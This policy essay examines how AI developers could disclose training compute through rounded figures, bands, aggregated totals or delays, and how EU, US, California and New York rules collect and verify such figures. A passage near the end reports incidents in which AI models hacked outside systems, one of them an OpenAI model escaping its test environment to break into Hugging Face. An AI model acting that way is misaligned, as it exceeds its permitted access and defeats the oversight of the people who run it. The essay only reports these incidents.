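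Their second argument is that journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm, especially when the government has few staff. Thousands of people are willing to examine AI systems, and they bring more varied knowledge than a company's own testers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) find support for this in computer security, where experts have long invited outsiders to look for flaws. They add that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix the flaws.

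These extra checkers can do much less with a compute figure than with a program. Anyone can run a program and look for a flaw, but a FLOP count alone can't show that a model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues seem to agree, since they don't include training compute among the areas where they most want more openness, which are data sources, safety and security practices, testing and effects on society.

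Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, question whether even legally required disclosure achieves its aims. Five of the ten authors also worked on the California report, so the paper is more a warning about how to write such laws than a rebuttal. It deals with training data and describes three gaps.

Disclosures often don't contain what people need. California's law on training data requires developers to state whether they used copyrighted works, but a writer who wants to know whether a particular book was included would need to search the data. Enforcement is also often weak. American food labels inspired many proposals for AI transparency, but in 1994 regulators found that 48 percent of the products they sampled misstated their vitamin content, and they later gave up random sampling. Even accurate information may change nothing if readers can't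 understand it or have no better product to choose.

Compute disclosures are easier to enforce than data summaries. An outsider can compare a compute figure with the model's test scores, its size and the developer's known chips, but can hardly verify a list of data sources from the finished model. Getting the public to act on compute figures is harder. Few people would choose a chatbot by its FLOP count, and a large figure is unlikely to cause the kind of local protest that followed the publication of fracking chemicals. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other specialists who can interpret them, and these specialists are almost the only likely readers of compute figures.

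Those specialists' work does suffer when companies publish little. Erben and colleagues write that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models they knew of that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their advice to the EU on limited data and informal conversations with companies' employees. The Commission could give its own advisers access to confidential figures, but independent researchers who disagreed with those advisers could not check the figures.

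Published figures also help researchers estimate the compute of models whose developers disclose nothing. Estimates from test scores rely on models with known compute, which include few of the largest ones. Each new figure from a leading developer would make these estimates more reliable. A regulator could use the better estimates to look for models that a company had failed to declare, and rivals could use them too.

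## Publishing ranges, totals or old figures

A developer that doesn't want to publish its exact training figures can round them, let a third party publish a total that combines them with other companies' figures, or release them late. A good compromise reduces the figures' usefulness to competitors more than their usefulness to researchers and the public.

### Rounding to one digit

The scoring notes that Stanford CRFM reproduces show that the Transparency Index accepts one significant figure for compute, tokens, parameters, chips and cost. Rounding this lightly hides little. Take the hypothetical model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 400 billion active parameters. If the developer has rounded both numbers, the compute lies between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ and the parameter count between 350 and 450 billion. A competitor can pair the extremes:

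fewest tokens = 4.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 trillion

most tokens = 5.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 26 trillion

The unrounded answer is 21 trillion tokens. The developer trained the model on between 37 and 75 tokens per parameter, so the competitor can still tell that the ratio was far above Chinchilla's 20. A company that answered every question in the Index would also give the token count directly, as 2 × 10¹³. Rounding therefore does not resolve Google's objection that competitors could combine the figures.

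Rounding to one significant figure also protects some companies more than others. A published 1 × 10²⁶ could mean any value from 9.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the top of the range is nearly 60 percent above the bottom. The difference is only 12 percent for a published 9 × 10²⁵. Bands that each span about the same factor, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, would treat companies more equally.

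### Wider bands

The EU already lets developers report the size of their training data in very wide bands. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of what it trained on. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, according to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es (2025). The AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, wanted developers to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe" (AI Office presentation, 2025).

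In their summaries, Google put Gemini 3 Pro in the top band and Meta did the same for Muse Spark. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, would also belong there. A competitor that knew the hypothetical model's exact compute and saw that it was in the top band could conclude only that it had fewer than about 830 billion active parameters.

Publishing a range works only if readers can't narrow it using the other published figures. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for training compute to two significant figures for the AI Office but only to the nearest order of magnitude for national authorities. National authorities also get the parameter count as a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. But they get the amount of training data to one significant figure and the compute needed for a sample task to two.

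Suppose the sample task is to generate 100,000 tokens, and the developer reports 8.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At two operations per parameter for each token, the model has about 400 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens of data, each used once, the training compute must be between 3.6 and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a much narrower range than an order of magnitude. The form is confidential, so competitors can't see these figures, but a public scheme with the same mix of entries would let them estimate training compute this closely.

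Competitors can also estimate undisclosed figures themselves. The table below assumes that a competitor can use the hypothetical model's price and speed to estimate its size to within a factor of two, and its test scores to estimate its compute to within a factor of 2.2.

| What the developer publishes | Tokens implied by the published figures | Tokens implied once the competitor adds its own estimates |
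|---|---|---|
| Exact compute and active parameters | 21 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Both to one significant figure | 17–26 trillion | 17–26 trillion |
| Compute to one significant figure, no parameters | no limit | 9–46 trillion |
| Compute of 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and 100–500 billion active parameters | 10–167 trillion | 10–83 trillion |
| Compute of 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, no parameters | no limit | 6–83 trillion |
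| Only that compute exceeds 10²⁵, or nothing | no limit | 5–92 trillion |

Leaving out the parameter count protects the developer more than rounding both numbers does, because a compute band alone gives a competitor hardly anything it could not have worked out already. A researcher who took the middle of that band, about 5.5 × 10²⁵, would still be wrong by at most a factor of 1.8. That is accurate enough for forecasting but not for checking a company's claims about efficiency.

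The last row would be much wider for reasoning models, because outsiders have little information about them. Competitors and researchers would therefore both learn more from a published band for these models.

A developer reveals the least by saying only that a model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Competitors learn little more than that the EU's rules for the largest models apply. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so a model above 10²⁵ could fall anywhere in a fiftyfold range.

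### Adding several companies together

Statistical agencies have long had to publish totals for industries with only a few firms. If only two mining companies operate in a region and the agency publishes their combined turnover, each can subtract its own and learn the other's. Agencies worry about this partly because a company that expects its figures to be exposed may refuse to answer or send in wrong numbers, and an AI developer might do the same.

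sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter in a handbook for such agencies, describes three common tests for whether a total is safe to publish:

- At least a minimum number of companies must contribute, usually three.
- The largest one or two companies must not make up more than a set share of the total.
- After subtracting the two largest companies, what remains must be at least p percent of the largest company's figure.

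The last test, the p% rule, deals with the second-largest company, the competitor best placed to do the subtraction. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British government statisticians, says p is typically between 5 and 25. Agencies keep the exact value secret because a company could use it to narrow its estimate further.

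Suppose three AI laboratories report the compute they used for training in a year to an agency, which publishes the total. Lab A used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Lab B 4.0 × 10²⁶ and Lab C 0.2 × 10²⁶, so the published total is 9.2 × 10²⁶. Lab B can subtract its own compute from the total and get 5.2 × 10²⁶, which is 4 percent above Lab A's true figure. Lab A can do the same and estimate Lab B's compute at 4.2 × 10²⁶, 5 percent too high.

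The total passes the first test because it has three contributors. It also passes a rule that no single company may account for more than 75 percent, because Lab A accounts for 54 percent. But it fails the p% rule with p at 10, because Lab C's figure would have to be at least 0.5 × 10²⁶ and is less than half that. The agency should either withhold the total or get written consent from both large laboratories, which British law allows.

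If Lab C had used 3.0 × 10²⁶ instead, Lab B's subtraction would give 8.0 × 10²⁶ for Lab A, which is 60 percent too high, and the total would easily pass the p% rule. However, the rule assumes that Lab B knows nothing about Lab C. If Lab B could estimate Lab C's compute to within 20 percent, it could put Lab A's between 4.4 and 5.6 × 10²⁶, an error of no more than 12 percent. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing capacity are less precise than this and cover more than training, but an agency would still need a stricter rule than it uses for mining companies because these estimates exist.

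When some companies publish their own figures, the others' figures are easier to work out from a total. sdcTools gives the example of a total for 100 companies, 99 of which publish their own figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the hundredth. A total that mixed open developers such as DeepSeek with closed ones would protect only the closed ones, and only if there were enough of them.

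Agencies also have to check each new table against the old ones. If one total covered all American laboratories and another left out one newcomer, subtracting the second from the first would give the newcomer's exact figure. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function recommends always using the same categories.

The public could still learn from a safe total how fast training is growing and roughly how much electricity it takes. A similar total already exists for hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Comparing this with a total for training would show what share of the chips' work goes into training models, which Kumar and Manning had to assume for their forecast.

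But a total doesn't show the scale of any one model's training, so a regulator could not use it to decide which models to test, and a journalist could not use it to check a company's claim about a model. A quarterly total might also jump when one laboratory finished a very large training run, which could alarm its rivals. A yearly total would make a single run harder to spot.

### How quickly a figure goes out of date

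A developer that waits can publish an exact figure for a model that no longer leads. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The uncertainty is modest, with a 90 percent range from fourfold to sixfold. For a model that was at the frontier when it came out, the gap after a delay is

frontier compute ÷ published compute = 5^(months of delay ÷ 12)

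| Delay after release | How many times larger the frontier is | With growth of 4–6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 2.0–2.4 |
| 12 months | 5 | 4–6 |
| 18 months | 11 | 8–15 |
| 24 months | 25 | 16–36 |

Growth may slow, because part of the past increase came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the frontier would be 13 times larger than a figure published after a two-year delay, instead of 25 times larger. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

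The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by about four months on general ability and by less than a year in cybersecurity. A six-month delay in publishing a figure is longer than the first lag, and a one-year delay is longer than both. After a year, the developers of these open-weight models would usually have matched the model the figure describes, so the figure could not help them reach that level sooner. It might still help a weaker company.

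Delay does less to prevent a rival from guessing how large the leader's current model is. A rival that reads a year-old figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can multiply by five, the current annual growth rate, and guess 2.5 × 10²⁶. The guess would be poor if the leader had changed its approach, as OpenAI probably did when it used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But a rival deciding whether to build a data center has to look ahead anyway. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Frontier training compute would grow 25-fold in that time on the current trend, so even a figure published on the day of release would be useful for that decision mainly as one more point on the trend line.

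Whether delay harms oversight depends on the purpose. A regulator needs the figure before release and would have to get it some other way. Forecasters would lose little because they work with trends over several years, but they would notice a slowdown up to a year late. Journalists could still check a company's claims, although customers and investors might already have acted on them. Knowing that their claims could be checked later might also make companies more careful.

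A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a compute range at release and a more precise figure a year later. A rule requiring this would have to say when the year begins. If it began at public release, a company could keep a powerful model for itself or selected customers and never have to publish anything.

### What happened when patents came out sooner

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 set a fixed delay for publishing US patent applications. The patent office publishes applications filed from November 29, 2000 after 18 months. Before the change, an application stayed secret until the office granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors.

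In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested the law's effects by pairing 316,563 American patents, with applications filed between 1998 and 2003, with European applications for the same inventions. Since 1977, Europe had published applications after 18 months, so the European applications show what would have happened without the change. In the 2022 draft, they estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years. They revised this to about a year and a half in the final version (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023).

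After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7 percent more citations from other inventors' later patents over ten years, relative to their European twins. The increase was only 5.7 percent over five years, and over three years citations fell. The time from application to the first few citations shortened by 25 to 29 percent, partly because nobody can cite an application before they can see it.

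Earlier publication also seems to have reduced wasted work. Later patents overlapped less with the inventions most similar to them and more with moderately similar ones, as one would expect if inventors built on others' work instead of repeating it. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) measured how often patent examiners objected to a new application because an older one already covered the idea, and found that such duplication fell by 2.9 to 14.3 percent, depending on the method. In biomedicine, companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner, according to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*.

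Hegde and colleagues found that companies raised their research spending by about 4 percent for roughly every 16 months by which the law sped up their publications. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, gas drillers seem to have experimented less once rivals could see which chemicals they used.

Legal protection probably explains much of the difference. A patent holder can stop others from using the invention and can also claim royalties for use between publication and grant. Drillers had no such rights over the chemicals they disclosed, and a company that publishes its training compute can't stop a rival from using as much. American inventors could also keep an application secret until grant if they gave up foreign protection, and about 8.6 percent of successful applicants did. The patent results are therefore weak evidence of what AI companies would do if they had to publish their methods without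 protection or exemptions.

The studies also compare a wait of 18 months with a longer one. They show that a technical description can still be valuable to others after 18 months. They do not show that waiting 18 months is better than waiting six, or that a company gains by publishing at all.

AI recipes can stay useful that long too. Z.ai used DeepSeek's latent attention in GLM-5 more than a year after DeepSeek described it in the V3 report, and Meta copied GPT-3's settings well over a year after OpenAI published them. But after 18 months, a compute figure is only about one-eleventh of the frontier. When OpenAI and DeepMind held back their GPT-3 and Gopher papers for some months, they delayed the recipe and the scale figures together. A developer that wanted to protect its recipe would have to withhold it for much longer than its compute figure, so releasing both on the same date would either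 expose the recipe too early or delay the figure longer than necessary.

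## Reporting in confidence to a regulator

A developer can also give its exact figures to a government agency that has to keep them secret. The EU has had rules for this kind of reporting since August 2025. The US government tried a similar system for about a year. California and New York have since passed reporting laws, but these deal with safety risks and require little information about training compute.

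### What the EU collects

*Article 52*, the European Commission's current text of the notification rule, requires developers to include in their notification evidence that their model has crossed the compute threshold. A developer can argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds out that a developer failed to notify it, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

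The two-week deadline also applies once a developer learns that a model *will* cross the threshold, so a notification can arrive before training starts. If the notification leaked at that point, rivals would learn about a large training run months before release, while they could still change their own plans.

The technical documentation is a fuller record than the notification. Annex XI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists its required contents, including training compute, training time, energy consumption, the number of data points and how the developer obtained and selected the data. The documentation duty applies to general-purpose models, so it covers many more models than the notification rule. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images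 or video. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

Developers write this documentation and keep it up to date, but they hand it over only when a regulator asks. The AI Office therefore doesn't automatically hold every developer's figures. This limits how much a thief could steal from the office, but a false figure could stay in a company's files for years before an official reads it.

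The European Commission can also inspect the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the trained parameters and the computers that run the model. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch what the testers do.

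### What the EU publishes

The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. For most models, the public could infer from a listing that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not how much more. If the Commission listed a model as soon as it received the notification, the list could reveal an unreleased model. The exception for trade secrets seems to allow the Commission to wait.

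Developers publish the summary of their training content themselves. It gives the amount of text in very wide bands and does not include compute. A member of the public who reads both documents therefore learns which models are large and roughly what kinds of data went into them.

The rules may not reach models that a company never releases. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But a developer may have to notify the regulator before it finishes training, so duties seem to begin earlier than release. Huxiu considers the question open to interpretation. The answer matters because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, and the public would have no product to help them guess the model's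 scale.

### What American governments collect

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies that were training or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the Commerce Department. The reports had to cover their training plans, their protection of the trained parameters and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of that speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so the two thresholds matched fairly well.

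The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully disclose information that a company supplied under a request for confidentiality, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports from AI developers. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting that September but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025. Few if any released models had crossed the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by then. The government does not appear to have published any of the figures it received, so researchers don't have them, as they would if developers had published them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything from them.

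Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), some reports go to the public and others go to the state. Large developers publish their safety plans and summaries of risk assessments. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

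Under California's law, a large developer confidentially sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming companies. The law's coverage depends on training compute, but developers do not have to report that figure, even to the state. The reports on internal use do cover unreleased models, which EU law may miss.

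New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and report annually. The state's public-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and business information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

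| Rule | What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | proof that a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP | within two weeks, possibly before training | the Commission | the model's name on a list |
| EU technical documentation | compute, training time, data, energy | on request | the AI Office and national authorities | nothing |
| EU training-content summary | broad description of the data | at release | the public | all of it |
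| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | training plans, security, test results, clusters | on an ongoing basis | Commerce Department | nothing |
| California, SB 53 | risks from internal use, safety incidents | every three months; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Office of Emergency Services | a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | safety incidents | within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | a yearly report |
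| California, AB 2013 | summary of training data | before release | the public | all of it |

### California's public data summaries and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013, a separate California law, requires developers to publish information about their training data that they might prefer to give a regulator in confidence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics they must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Developers can give dataset sizes as ranges. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022 by companies of any size.

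Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. In its latest brief, it adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect for their own models. Much like the Pennsylvania drillers who objected to publishing their chemicals, xAI is objecting to disclosing its recipe.

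California replies that the law requires only a general description and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state also told the appeals court that informing the public was "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues in a brief supporting the law that courts should be lenient towards rules requiring accurate information about commercial products. The institute summarizes the brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

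On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that xAI's fear of enforcement was real enough to let it sue, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports, but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force.

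In the March order, Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that data summaries are harmless to the companies that publish them. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the law also doesn't specify how detailed a summary has to be. OpenAI and xAI have both published summaries that describe their data in broad categories, which would be of little use to a rival. If California accepts summaries like these, the requirement will do xAI little harm, but it will also give the public little information.

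A similar challenge to a compute rule would raise the question of whether a FLOP total is a trade secret. American law generally requires a trade secret to have economic value because others don't know it. A developer would struggle to show this for a conventional model, whose compute outsiders can estimate fairly well, but would have a better case for a reasoning model or an itemized account of its compute.

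Confidential reporting avoids much of the property argument, because in two past cases the problem was disclosure beyond the regulator. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for revealing its trade secrets after explicitly promising to keep them confidential. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists.

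The free-speech argument can still apply to a confidential report. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California rule that required online companies to give the state confidential written assessments of how their services might harm children. The court objected to forcing companies to give opinions on a contested subject. A FLOP count is a fact, so requiring one should be easier to defend than requiring a written assessment of risk.

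### Keeping the figures secret

In Ding's model of safety warnings, a confidential channel can greatly reduce pursuit, but only if rivals never see the reports. The EU AI Act tries to ensure this through its main secrecy rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The rule requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions for cases such as whistleblowers exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Regulators must also request only the data they need, protect it against hackers and delete it once it has served its purpose.

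Deleting reports protects developers, but it can also remove evidence of what a regulator knew. If a model later caused harm, investigators might want to see whether the developer had reported the model accurately and whether officials had read the report.

Hackers have stolen confidential files from regulators before. In 2016, they broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings reports before publication. The agency later said traders had made at least \$4.1 million from the information. In late 2020, hackers stole documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency and posted some of them online, including some that had been altered. Training notifications would also be most valuable for a few months, and a state-backed follower might want them more than an ordinary thief would.

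No leak of training figures from the AI Office seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence of good security, because the office had held its enforcement powers for just four months and a successful spy would keep the theft secret.

Public-records requests are a smaller danger. EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for its documents, but it can withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests unless a greater public interest requires disclosure. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that federal agencies can withhold business information that a company keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. But under the July 2026 regulation, if the Commission asks a company to mark the secrets in a document and the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as containing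 none.

The regulation also allows some disclosure when the Commission brings a case. Suppose the Commission accuses Lab A of reporting too little compute, partly by comparing its figures with documents from Lab B. Lab A has a right to defend itself, so its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read Lab B's documents in full. They can't show them to Lab A or use them for anything except the case, and the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm Lab B too much.

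These lawyers and experts can't be Lab A's employees when they get access. If they take a job with Lab A or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The rule doesn't forbid them from taking the job. An expert who remembers that Lab B spent 40 percent of its compute on reinforcement learning can truthfully confirm having no documents and still take that knowledge to the new employer.

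An official who reads a compute report could later join a competitor and use what they remember. The EU's founding treaty forbids officials to reveal business information even after they leave. For two years after leaving, they also have to report new jobs to their former institution, which can prohibit a job if there is a conflict of interest. But the people best able to understand a compute report are also the people AI companies most want to hire, and nobody can prove which remembered fact influenced a decision. The risk is greater for an itemized report than for a total, since it is easier to remember and use the fact that half the compute went on reinforcement learning than a figure like 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

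### Checking what developers report

A developer can falsify a confidential figure more easily than a published one, because fewer people can compare it with other evidence. Erben and colleagues propose reporting compute by two methods, but this would not expose false numbers that are consistent with each other. The regulator needs records the developer doesn't control to detect those.

The company that rents out the chips has such records. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but its cloud provider's bills show that it rented 10,000 H100s for 60 days. That is 14.4 million chip-hours, and at peak 8-bit speed the chips could have performed

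14.4 million × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations

The reported figure would mean the chips had averaged less than 9 percent of their peak. DeepSeek's chips averaged about a sixth of peak for V3, so the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the developer had run on them. The answer could be innocent, such as failed experiments or serving customers. Bills show how much computing a customer could have done but not what it was for.

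Executive Order 14110 would have given the Commerce Department another way to check developers' reports, because it required reports on large clusters as well as on models. It also told the department to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Neither measure is a complete check. A developer could split its work among clusters below the reporting threshold, and Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings, so it has no outside provider whose records a regulator could compare with its reports.

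An auditor could go further by reading the developer's internal logs and interviewing its engineers. Huxiu describes American state laws as controlling training indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. It considers any contract an expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. However, these evaluations mainly cover a model's abilities and risks, and testing the finished model does not show an expert how much compute was used to train it.

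Cryptography could reduce how much an auditor needs to see. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training runs by repeating small parts of them. In a simplified version, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals during training. For each saved copy, it computes a hash, a short code that would change completely if anyone altered a single number in the copy, and immediately sends the hash to the regulator. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but the developer can't change them later without being detected.

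After training, the regulator picks a few intervals at random. For each one, the developer supplies the saved copy, the training text and the settings to a secure computer, which repeats that part of the training and checks that it arrives at the next saved copy. If a share f of the intervals is false and the regulator checks n of them, then

chance of finding at least one false interval = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

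If a tenth of the intervals are false, checking 20 gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. If there are 10,000 intervals, repeating 20 takes 0.2 percent of the original compute. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way or add them in the same order.

This method can confirm that a developer did the training it described, but not that it did no other training. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, therefore treats verifying declared runs and verifying undeclared runs as separate challenges. To find an undeclared run, a regulator would have to account for the developer's chips or hear about it from an employee.

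A simpler use of hashes would suit delayed publication. The developer publishes a hash of its exact compute figure when it releases a model, and publishes the figure itself a year later. Anyone can then check that the figure hasn't changed, although it could have been false from the start. The developer has to add a long random string to the figure before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could try every likely figure until one matched. With two significant figures, there are only 90 possibilities between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

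Penalties also affect whether developers report honestly. California can fine a company up to \$1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for a developer with more than \$500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its revenue, which would be \$300 million for a company with \$10 billion in revenue. Even a large fine deters false reporting only if the regulator might discover it.

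### The AI Office's staff and its first requests

The AI Office has "more than 140 staff members, including over 40 in its AI safety unit", according to a Commission reply quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also has outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist appointed as lead scientific adviser.

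Forty people can read compute reports from all the large developers, since each may be only a few pages long, but they can't audit every developer's logs or test every model in depth. The office is still working out how to do some inspections, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe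 and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into outside systems. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Huxiu reports that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* notes that the Commission did not name the recipients. Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

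These requests show that the regulator uses its powers and can act quickly. They aren't evidence that compute reports are useful, because the hacking incidents were already public and would have given the Commission a reason to ask questions anyway. The published accounts don't show whether any company's compute figure led the office to test a model, reject an exemption or discover a missing notification, so outsiders can expect confidential compute reports to help but can't yet confirm that they do.

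### Who would notice if the regulator did nothing

Outsiders have been able to check whether developers comply with the EU's requirement to publish summaries of their training content. Five days after enforcement began, AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 more should exist. It graded 38 of the 39, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the official template calls for them. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL could find a summary.

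The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the law, and some companies may have good legal reasons for not publishing a separate summary for a model. But anyone can repeat the search, and the AI Office has to answer for gaps that journalists can see. Outsiders can't check confidential documentation this way. If 20 developers had failed to prepare their compute records, or the AI Office had never asked for them, the public would have no list of the missing files.

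The EU has opened three routes for complaints. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and if their complaint leads to a formal case, the Commission must hear their views before closing it. Other people and businesses can use a general complaint form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that both groups must identify themselves, while people who work with AI companies can report violations anonymously through a separate tool.

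The anonymous tool is the most relevant to compute. A customer can notice a missing public summary but cannot tell that a developer reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 2 × 10²⁵, whereas an engineer who worked on the run might know. Whistleblowers can also reveal undeclared training runs, which neither a hash nor a comparison of reported figures can do.

Other agencies could also check the regulator if it shared its reports with them. Anthropic, for example, has offered access to its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which also supports the Commission. But every additional copy of a report can leak. If one agency in each of the EU's 27 member states had a copy, and each had, for illustration, an independent 2 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 42 percent. This added risk explains why national authorities get a less precise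 compute figure than the AI Office under the Model Documentation Form.

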